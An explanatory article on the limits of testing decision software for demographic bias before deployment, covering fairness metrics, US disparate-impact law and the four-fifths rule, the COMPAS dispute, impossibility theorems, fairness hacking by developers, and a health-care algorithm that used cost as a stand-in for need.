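# Limits of testing AI systems for demographic bias before deployment

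## What a bias test before release measures

Companies and public agencies use software to make or shape decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview, which defendants to treat as likely to reoffend, and which welfare claims to investigate. In a pre-deployment bias test, the developer measures how such a system treats men and women, older and younger people, or different racial groups before it affects anyone. A bias audit is a bias test that someone other than the developer does or checks, often to meet a law such as New York City's on automated hiring tools. Race, sex and age are protected attributes, which means the law restricts treating people differently based on them.

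The value of a good result depends on three things. The first is which fairness metric the tester used, because another might have given the opposite result. The second is which proxies the test failed to detect. A proxy is a variable that carries information about something else, as a postcode does about race. The third is whether results obtained before release still hold once the system is in use.

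### The steps of a test

Suppose a firm wants software to decide which applicants advance to an interview. The tester picks the groups to compare, here men and women. The firm has files on 100 men and 100 women it hired, and the software can score their old applications as if they had just arrived. The tester also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and that the test treats as the truth. Here, the label is whether a supervisor rated the person's work as good after a year. The tester then chooses a metric and a threshold beyond which a gap between the groups counts as a problem, computes the metric for each group, and compares the results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) similarly describes standard practice as computing a single number over a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold.

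Each of these choices limits what the test can find. The data cover only people the firm hired, and nobody knows how the applicants it turned away would have performed. The choice of groups can also hide bias. In *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, and four other federal agencies told employers to compare men with women, and racial groups with one another, but not subgroups such as Black women and white men. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The agencies thought a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, but it can happen. Suppose a tool advances 60% of Black men and white women but 40% of Black women and white men,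 and the four subgroups are the same size. The tool then advances 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, so comparisons by race alone or sex alone show no difference.

Testing the subgroups separately creates another problem, because they are smaller. Ferrara found that the usual metrics often flag gaps that are essentially noise in small subgroups, while a rigid threshold misses real gaps in large groups. Ferrara proposes replacing the single number with a statistical test that accounts for group size and identifies the groups too small to draw any conclusion about.

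### Four counts and the metrics built on them

Once the software has scored the 200 files, each person falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix, a table that compares the system's decisions with the recorded labels.

| | Advanced, rated good (true positive) | Advanced, not rated good (false positive) | Rejected, rated good (false negative) | Rejected, not rated good (true negative) |
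|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 women | 32 | 8 | 18 | 42 |

Most fairness metrics are fractions built from these counts.

| Metric | Calculation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | advanced ÷ whole group | 50% | 40% |
| Base rate | rated good ÷ whole group | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | advanced and good ÷ all rated good | 80% | 64% |
| False positive rate | advanced and not good ÷ all not rated good | 20% | 16% |
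| False positive share | advanced and not good ÷ whole group | 10% | 8% |
| False discovery rate | advanced and not good ÷ all advanced | 20% | 20% |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, which a tester can know only through the label. The last three rows are easy to confuse because their numerators are the same 10 men and 8 women, and only the denominator changes. How a false positive affects the person depends on what the system is used for. In hiring, it benefits the applicant, and the harm comes from false negatives, when the software rejects capable applicants. When a system flags people for detention or a fraud investigation, a false positive harms the person flagged.

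The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. The tool doesn't meet demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates and therefore an impact ratio of 1. It also doesn't meet equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The gap is clearest in the true positive rates, since the tool advances 80% of the men who went on to do well but only 64% of the women who did. But the false discovery rate is the same for both sexes, so a tester who reported only that rate would have found no difference between them.

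A score is calibrated across groups if it corresponds to the same real frequency of the outcome in each group, so that among people who score 7 out of 10, the same proportion of men and women do well. If "advance" and "reject" are the only two scores, the software in the example is calibrated for "advance", where 80% of both men and women did well, but not for "reject", where 20% of the men and 30% of the women did well.

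If supervisors had instead rated only 40 of the women as good, and the software had advanced 32 of them and 8 other women, the selection rates and the impact ratio of 0.8 would stay the same. But the women's true positive rate would be 32 out of 40, or 80%, the same as the men's, and their false positive rate would drop to 8 out of 60, about 13%. The impact ratio alone therefore cannot distinguish a tool that passes over capable women from one that finds capable women and men equally often in groups with different base rates. However, a tester can compute it without knowing how anybody performed. When base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot satisfy all of these metrics together. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, made this widely known.

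### Group metrics and counterfactual tests

All of these metrics describe groups, so they can reveal a pattern across many decisions but not its cause or which people would have fared differently. A counterfactual test works on one application at a time. The tester changes only a demographic signal, such as the name at the top of a CV, submits the document again and compares the outputs. If the cut-off is 70 and the CV scores 72 under a man's name and 68 under a woman's, changing the name changes the outcome.

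Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, writes the comparison as

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

where s is the software's score, x is the original application, and x′ is the same application with the protected attributes and their close proxies set to the values of the advantaged group. A negative Δ means that those signals lowered the score. The decision itself changes only if x and x′ land on opposite sides of the cut-off. The four-point penalty above sinks a borderline candidate and makes no difference to a very strong or a very weak one, which is why Barach counts flipped decisions as well as lost points.

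Counterfactual tests and group metrics each miss problems that the other can catch. Suppose software ignores names but marks down career breaks, and more women than men have taken one. A counterfactual test that swaps names finds no bias, even though the selection rates for men and women differ. Group metrics detect that gap, but they do not show whether it comes from an unfair penalty or from a qualification the job really needs. They can also miss unfairness when effects offset each other. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, so the overall rates match but individuals are still treated differently according to their group.

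### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US employment law draws a loosely similar distinction. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant because of race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court held that it applies to disparate impact as well. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. The Court ruled against the requirements even though lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. Congress added disparate impact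 to the statute in 1991.

A disparate-impact claim that reaches trial now has three steps, according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can respond that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves that, the person suing must show that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio is relevant to only part of the first step.

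The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the regulatory text (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring example passes because its ratio is exactly 0.8. In the 1979 answers, the EEOC worked through a similar case, in which 60% of white applicants get the job, compared with 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios are 0.80 and 0.75, so under the rule there is evidence of adverse impact only for American Indians.

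The agencies called this a rule of thumb for keeping enforcers' attention on serious discrepancies, not a definition of discrimination, and they wrote in exceptions. A smaller gap may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, while a larger one may not if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

Some arithmetic shows why those exceptions exist. If 39 women advance in the hiring example instead of 40, the ratio falls to 0.78 and the tool fails. But with 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, even if the software had no tendency to favour either sex. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.9 and the tool passes, although chance is not a credible explanation for the gap.

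Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule for reasons like these, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022). Significance tests are also open to argument. Two standard ones, the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test, can disagree on the same data, and the parties may dispute whether to compare firefighters who serve Brooklyn, for example, with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The paper concludes that failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

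They also object to how computer scientists turned the rule into a formula. The best-known version divides by the selection rate of the majority group, whereas the regulation uses the group with the highest rate. The result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If 98% of men and 96% of women pass a screen, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, which looks harmless, but women fail twice as often as men. Several popular fairness toolkits nonetheless suggested a threshold of 0.8. The documentation for one of them, Aequitas, extended it to other metrics, such as the false positive rate, for which it has no legal basis. Barach still calls the four-fifths rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' own account of it.

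Its official standing is now in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing Title VII requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they provide for liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. In the Office's view, disparate impact should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders disagree, arguing that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the Justice Department relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

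The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, has removed its references to the guidelines, effective July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The firm expects little practical effect on private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. None of these actions repeals the 1991 statute or overrules *Griggs*.

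The guidelines have never covered age, so the four-fifths rule has no formal role in age cases. In 2005 the Supreme Court still allowed disparate-impact claims under the separate age discrimination law. The Office of Legal Counsel did not address those claims.

An employer cannot simply adjust the results when a test shows a gap. Fearing a disparate-impact claim, New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost such a claim.

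### Two kinds of proxy

Deleting a protected attribute from the data does not prevent disparate treatment by software because, as Ferrara explains, other variables encode the attribute. An input proxy is an input variable that reveals a protected attribute, such as a women's college on a CV or a postcode in a segregated city. A model that never receives a column for sex can reconstruct much of that information from such details, even if no single detail reveals much by itself.

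Input proxies are a particular problem for counterfactual tests, because the tester has to list the signals to change. Barach acknowledges that the audit misses any proxy not on the list. In his experiments on public data, correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but left it short of what he calls legal parity, because features he had classed as merit still carried information about the protected groups. Whether a feature is merit or proxy is often a judgement about the job. For example, years of continuous employment may reflect both experience and who looks after children.

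A label proxy, on the output side of the system, is a recorded outcome that stands in for something one wants to predict but cannot observe. The cost of a patient's care, for instance, may stand in for medical need. The firm in the example wants to predict who will do good work, but it has only supervisors' ratings.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 women did good work, as in the table, but supervisors gave only 40 of them a good rating. Software trained on those ratings will tend to learn the supervisors' preferences, and it may well reject the 10 women they underrated. If it does, the tester sees that the software advanced 32 of the 40 women with good ratings and reports a true positive rate of 80%, equal to the men's. Measured against the women's actual work, the rate is 64% (32 of 50). The tester would see the same figures if only 40 women had done good work, and nothing in the test data distinguishes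 the two situations. Errors in the ratings affect every metric that relies on them. The impact ratio does not rely on them, but it is 0.8 in both situations, so it cannot show which one is true.

### From the test set to the job

A test measures how a system behaved on one set of people. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it processes in use. It can create a gap between groups even if the software stays the same. Suppose the tool advances half of the applicants without a career break and a fifth of those with one. In the old files, 10% of the men and 10% of the women had taken a break, so 47% of each group advanced and the impact ratio was 1. Then the firm advertises to parents returning to work, and half of the women who apply have taken a break, but still 10% of the men. Now 35% of women advance, compared with 47% of men, and the ratio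 is 0.74.

Other people may also affect the decision. The EEOC and its partner agencies first look for adverse impact in the total selection process, which combines application forms, interviews, tests and background checks, and examine the separate components if the whole process shows a gap. Hiring software is usually one of several components. A recruiter may accept its recommendations for some candidates and overrule them for others, and a test of the software alone does not measure those choices.

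## COMPAS: risk scores found both fair and unfair

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that the score was fair because it meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Both sides used the same records, and their main figures were compatible, but they judged fairness by different metrics. Because the two groups had different base rates of reoffending, an imperfect score like COMPAS could not satisfy both metrics exactly. Courts were already using COMPAS, but a developer who tests a score before release faces the same conflict.

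### ProPublica's figures

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software produces a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) points out that race is not an input and puts the number of inputs above 100. But according to the *Official Response to Science Advances* by equivant (formerly Northpointe), the risk score does not use most of the 137 questionnaire items.

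For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. Reporters matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

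The main comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of records, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. The counts below are ProPublica's, and all the percentages are calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
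| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (rated higher risk) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False positive share | 22% | 14% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score, so they had a higher false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the score fails to flag). Both kinds of error therefore favoured white defendants. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history, the current charge and later reoffending, ProPublica found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

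### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe published a 37-page critique. Its preferred metrics start from the score, because a judge who reads a score doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend. They measure how many people with a given score go on to reoffend. One such metric is precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, or one minus the false discovery rate. In Broward County it was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk score was, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

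The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova checked this defence against ProPublica's data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). She found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and that its precision was about equal across races at any cut-off of 4 or above, but that error rates were unequal at every cut-off. The choice of cut-off was in dispute because Northpointe had accused ProPublica of inflating the false positives by counting medium scores as higher risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%, and the ratio between them grew from two to three.

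ProPublica's rejoinder also argued that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. This contradicts its own figures, which were 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. ProPublica had misread the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio is the factor by which a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and it was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. White defendants' odds rose by a larger factor, but they started lower and remained lower.

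Northpointe's defence also depended on which attribute the tester compared. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. A judge who read a high score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

So an auditor could truthfully have passed or failed COMPAS, depending on the definition of fairness used. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives an example in which AVOIR, a fairness-auditing tool, confirms ProPublica's claim when the auditor enters one definition and Northpointe's when the auditor enters another.

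### Why both could be right

The conflict follows from the way the metrics share the same counts. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is p × N, and a score with true positive rate TPR flags TPR × p × N of them. These correct flags make up a fraction PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

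FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two terms are the same for both. The first term still differs whenever the base rates do, so the false positive rates must differ too. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, each with a precision and true positive rate of 0.7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
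| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged (so that 70% are correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Yet the score flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both.

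A developer can close this gap only by making the groups differ on another measure. To lower group A's false positive rate to 12.9% while keeping precision at 70%, the score would have to flag only 150 of group A's 500 reoffenders instead of 350. If the developer instead aimed for a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, 78% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend but only 60% of those flagged in group B. A judge would then have reason to take a flag more seriously for someone in group A.

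Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS scores in Broward County had the same precision (59%) and false positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28% to around 70%.

### What the theorems prove

Chouldechova showed that if a score with a cut-off has the same precision in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. It can also disappear if the score wrongly flags nobody in either group. Precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both, and the score can still miss the same share of reoffenders in each. A tool that flagged only people certain to reoffend would meet the no-false-flags condition, but no such tool exists for predicting crime.

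Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, with no cut-off. They treat each score as a probability and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, among people with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
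- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that people with identical recorded features always have the same outcome. The theorem holds for any way of producing the scores, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a program's.

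The reason takes only a few lines. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to the number of people with the outcome. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. In a group with base rate p, then, p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means perfect prediction. With base rates of 50% and 30% and an average score of 0.7 for reoffenders in both groups, the average scores for everyone else are 0.3 and 0.129, the same gap as before.

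This version of calibration is stricter than the one in Chouldechova's paper, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so they could meet only the looser definition.

The theorems rule out closing all the gaps completely, but not narrowing them all at once, so improving one fairness metric does not always worsen another. Suppose the score in the table had started out worse for group B, catching only 150 of its 300 reoffenders and wrongly flagging 70 other people. The gaps with group A would have been 20 percentage points in the true positive rate, 20 in the false positive rate and about 2 in precision. If better records then improved the score for group B to the level in the table, the gaps in the true positive rate and precision would fall to zero, and the gap in the false positive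 rate would fall to 17 points.

The choice becomes harder once a developer can't make the scores any more accurate. If Broward County had raised the cut-off for Black defendants only, it would have narrowed the gaps in false positive and false negative rates but widened the gap in precision.

### How large the trade-offs are in practice

Few testers insist on exact equality. Kleinberg and his co-authors also covered approximate fairness, proving that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must approach either equal base rates or perfect prediction. This does not establish how far the data can be from both conditions when the permitted gap is, say, five percentage points.

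In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that are arithmetically possible for two groups. When the groups could differ by up to five percentage points on each metric, they found many such combinations, as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. For example, a hypothetical score could flag 280 people correctly and 95 wrongly in a group of 1,000 with a 50% base rate, and 240 correctly and 100 wrongly in another 1,000 with a 40% base rate. The false negative rates would be 44% and 40%, the false positive rates 19% and 17%, and the precision 75% and 71%, so every gap is under five points. These base rates are close to those in Broward County, although the hypothetical score is more accurate than COMPAS was.

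Bell and colleagues then looked for such selections in five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and US census data. The results depended on more than the gap in base rates. For the Ukrainian maths exam, with base rates of 40% in rural areas and 28% in urban ones, fair selections existed for lists covering anywhere from 5% to 90% of the students. The Ukrainian language exam had a smaller gap, with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, but no fair selection existed at any length because all the metrics are harder to satisfy when the outcome is rare. Combining attributes such as race and sex also tends to make fair selections harder to find, since the base rates of the smaller groups usually differ more.

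However, the search had access to the real outcomes, so it showed that a fair list of people existed but not that a model trained on past data would produce it. COMPAS was not one of the datasets.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) provides better evidence about working models. The researchers studied four programs that had to choose whom to help: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas; housing inspections in San Jose; support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador; and assistance for school projects seeking donations on the website DonorsChoose. The last was a simulation on public data. They measured fairness by recall, also called the true positive rate. In Kansas, the models they would have picked without considering fairness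 had 40% to 100% higher recall for white people than for Black people.

To fix this, they used older data to set a separate cut-off for each group, so that recall was equal and the total number of people selected stayed the same. They then tested the cut-offs on later data. In Kansas, recall was nearly equal for Black and white people, and in all four programs precision changed by no more than one percentage point. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data, varied more from one period to the next.

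This is good evidence that a program can sometimes correct one kind of unfairness with almost no loss of accuracy. But the study compared overall accuracy with a single fairness metric, so it does not show that recall, false positive rates and precision can all be equalized together. Rodolfa and colleagues also suspect that short lists helped. The Kansas program could reach only 500 people, and many others in need were just below the cut-off, so swapping some names for others reduced accuracy very little. COMPAS rated 46% of the defendants in ProPublica's comparison as higher risk. A program that selects that many people has to make larger adjustments further down the list, where fewer people have the outcome.

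By contrast, Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues studied pretrial release in Broward County itself and concluded in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that the trade-off between public safety and common definitions of fairness can be large. The size of this trade-off therefore seems to depend on the program, and a developer can measure it on the data at hand before assuming it is trivial or too large to accept.

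### Who bears each error

The theorems do not show which metric should be allowed to differ between groups. The argument for equalizing each one depends largely on who is harmed when it is unequal.

The false positive rate matters most to people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova calculated its effect on them under a simple rule that gives everyone above the cut-off the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. For these people, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were 12 months in jail and the minimum were no jail time, the Broward County rates would mean an average of 5.4 months for Black defendants who were not arrested again and 2.8 months for white defendants who were not. Real judges do not follow scores this mechanically, but the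 calculation shows why precision offers these defendants little reassurance, since it measures how reliable a flag is rather than their own chance of being flagged.

A false negative in court benefits the defendant and harms the victim of the later crime. In a program that offers help, a false negative harms the person overlooked. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on false negatives in assistance programs and on false positives in punitive ones, such as bail decisions. The same score can serve both purposes. A county that used COMPAS to offer drug treatment would have reason to worry about the 48% of white reoffenders with low scores, whom ProPublica had described as the beneficiaries of the bias.

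Without calibration, a 7 might mean a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a decision-maker would then have a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Equal selection rates have fewer defenders in criminal justice. Chouldechova considers them hard to justify for predicting reoffending, although they make more sense in hiring or admissions. Amsterdam had to make a similar choice between measures of fairness when it tested software for checking welfare applications.

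A fairness result from testing may not last if a group's base rate later changes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, examined the case where the base rate changes but people with a given outcome in that group still look the same to the model. Equal error rates survive the change, but equal selection rates and equal precision generally do not. For example, a score with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% has a precision of 70% in two groups whose base rates are both 40%. If one group's base rate drops to 30%, its error rates stay the same and its precision falls to 60%. Assuming that people with the same outcome still look the same to the model is a strong assumption, because whatever changes how often people reoffend may also change what their records look like.

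Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error-rate metrics on principle. They argue that these rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so they can differ even when a decision-maker treats people with the same risk identically. For example, a court might face defendants whose true risk of reoffending is either 70% or 20%, and detain everyone at 70%. If 600 of 1,000 people in group A have the higher risk, the group's base rate is 50%. If only 200 of 1,000 people in group B do, its base rate is 30%. The court would wrongly detain 180 of the 500 people in group A who would not have reoffended, or 36%, and 60 of the 700 in group B, or about 9%. The court could equalize these rates by changing only group B's treatment, but it would have to detain 240 people in group B whose risk is only 20% while releasing everyone in group A with that same risk, with no clear benefit to anyone.

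The example assumes that the court knows each person's true risk, which calibration alone cannot establish. Suppose the software gives everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 30%. Each score matches the group's average risk, so the software passes a calibration test. With a cut-off of 40%, the court would detain all of group A, including 400 people whose risk is 20%, and release all of group B, including 200 whose risk is 70%. A developer could produce similar scores by relying on postcodes in a segregated city and leaving out individual details. The difference in error rates would expose this problem, even though equal error rates would be a poor goal in the first example.

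Both sides also measured reoffending by arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people in the data may have reoffended without being arrested. If police were more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the data would overstate the difference in their reoffending rates, and a score calibrated to the data would reproduce that error in court. Some Black defendants ProPublica counted as correctly flagged might have had no new arrest under equal policing, and some white defendants it counted as false positives might have reoffended undetected.

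### Discrimination-hacking

A developer who chooses a metric after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the model look best. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term discrimination-hacking for selecting a model because its fairness results look good on a particular sample, though they may not hold elsewhere. This can be deliberate or accidental. The name refers to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one appears statistically significant.

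Meding and Hagendorff describe a similar practice, which they call fairness hacking. One form is to compute many metrics and report only a favourable one. Another is to keep the metric fixed and add or remove protected attributes. They use COMPAS as an example but say that they cannot accuse ProPublica or Northpointe of doing it on purpose. They compare the practice to p-hacking, although a scientist usually wants to find an effect, whereas a company usually wants to find no discrimination.

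That difference weakens the Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for the gaps a tester will find by chance when comparing many attributes. The correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. A racial gap with a p-value of 0.01 is significant at the usual 5% threshold, but if a developer adds nine irrelevant attributes to the test, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the gap is no longer significant.

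The choice of sample gives a developer similar freedom. A hiring tool that advances 50% of men and 37.5% of women in the long run has a true impact ratio of 0.75 and should fail the four-fifths rule. In a test on 100 men and 100 women, it would still score 0.8 or better, and so pass, about 35% of the time. A developer who tested five separate samples and reported only the best result would get a pass about 88% of the time without falsifying any data.

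Developers have even more choice among models, because a task rarely has only one good one. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain that many models can be equally accurate overall yet make different predictions about the same person and affect demographic groups differently. They conclude that companies in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models. In employment, there is some legal basis for such a duty in the last step of a disparate-impact claim, which concerns these alternatives.

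A careful company may be right to train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups, but the result may be misleading. The chosen model's gap is small partly because the model is fairer and partly because of chance in the test set. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, found that formal definitions of a less discriminatory model have fundamental difficulties without held-out data, meaning data that played no part in building or choosing the models. A company can reduce the problem by choosing the model on one set of data and measuring its fairness once on another.

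A firm searching for a less discriminatory model also needs a way to decide when to stop, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a procedure that a firm can use to show that its search was sufficient.

Scientists limit p-hacking by registering a study's design with a neutral party before they run it. A developer could do the same for a bias test by naming the groups, the label, the metric, the cut-off, the largest acceptable gap and the test data in advance, then publishing the result whatever it was. This would stop a developer from drawing five samples and reporting one, and would let outsiders see when a company had changed its metric after a bad result. Another option is multiverse analysis, which Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) recommend in *One Model Many Scores*. It repeats an evaluation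 under many reasonable combinations of design choices and shows how much the result varies.

Registering a metric in advance works less well when the developer can predict which one will be favourable. Ordinary training methods tend to produce scores that are roughly calibrated for large groups, so Northpointe could have committed to calibration by race with little risk of failing. Meding and Hagendorff acknowledge that countermeasures against picking a favourable metric are still at an early stage. A registered test would be more informative if the court or agency that uses the score chose the metric, after deciding which errors it was least willing to impose on people.

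## A US health-care algorithm that used cost to stand for need

Good error rates or calibration mean little if the label records the wrong thing. A large US hospital used commercial software to pick patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. The hospital wanted the patients with the greatest medical need, but the software ranked them by how much it predicted their care would cost the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but among patients with the same score, the Black patients were sicker.

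Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found the problem in software already in use (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper did not name the manufacturer, but Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, responded to the criticism, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*.

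### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims data from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications, procedures and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

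The researchers also used hospital records to measure illness directly. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, and compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results showed the same pattern, with more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at a given score, so the finding did not depend on the condition counts alone.

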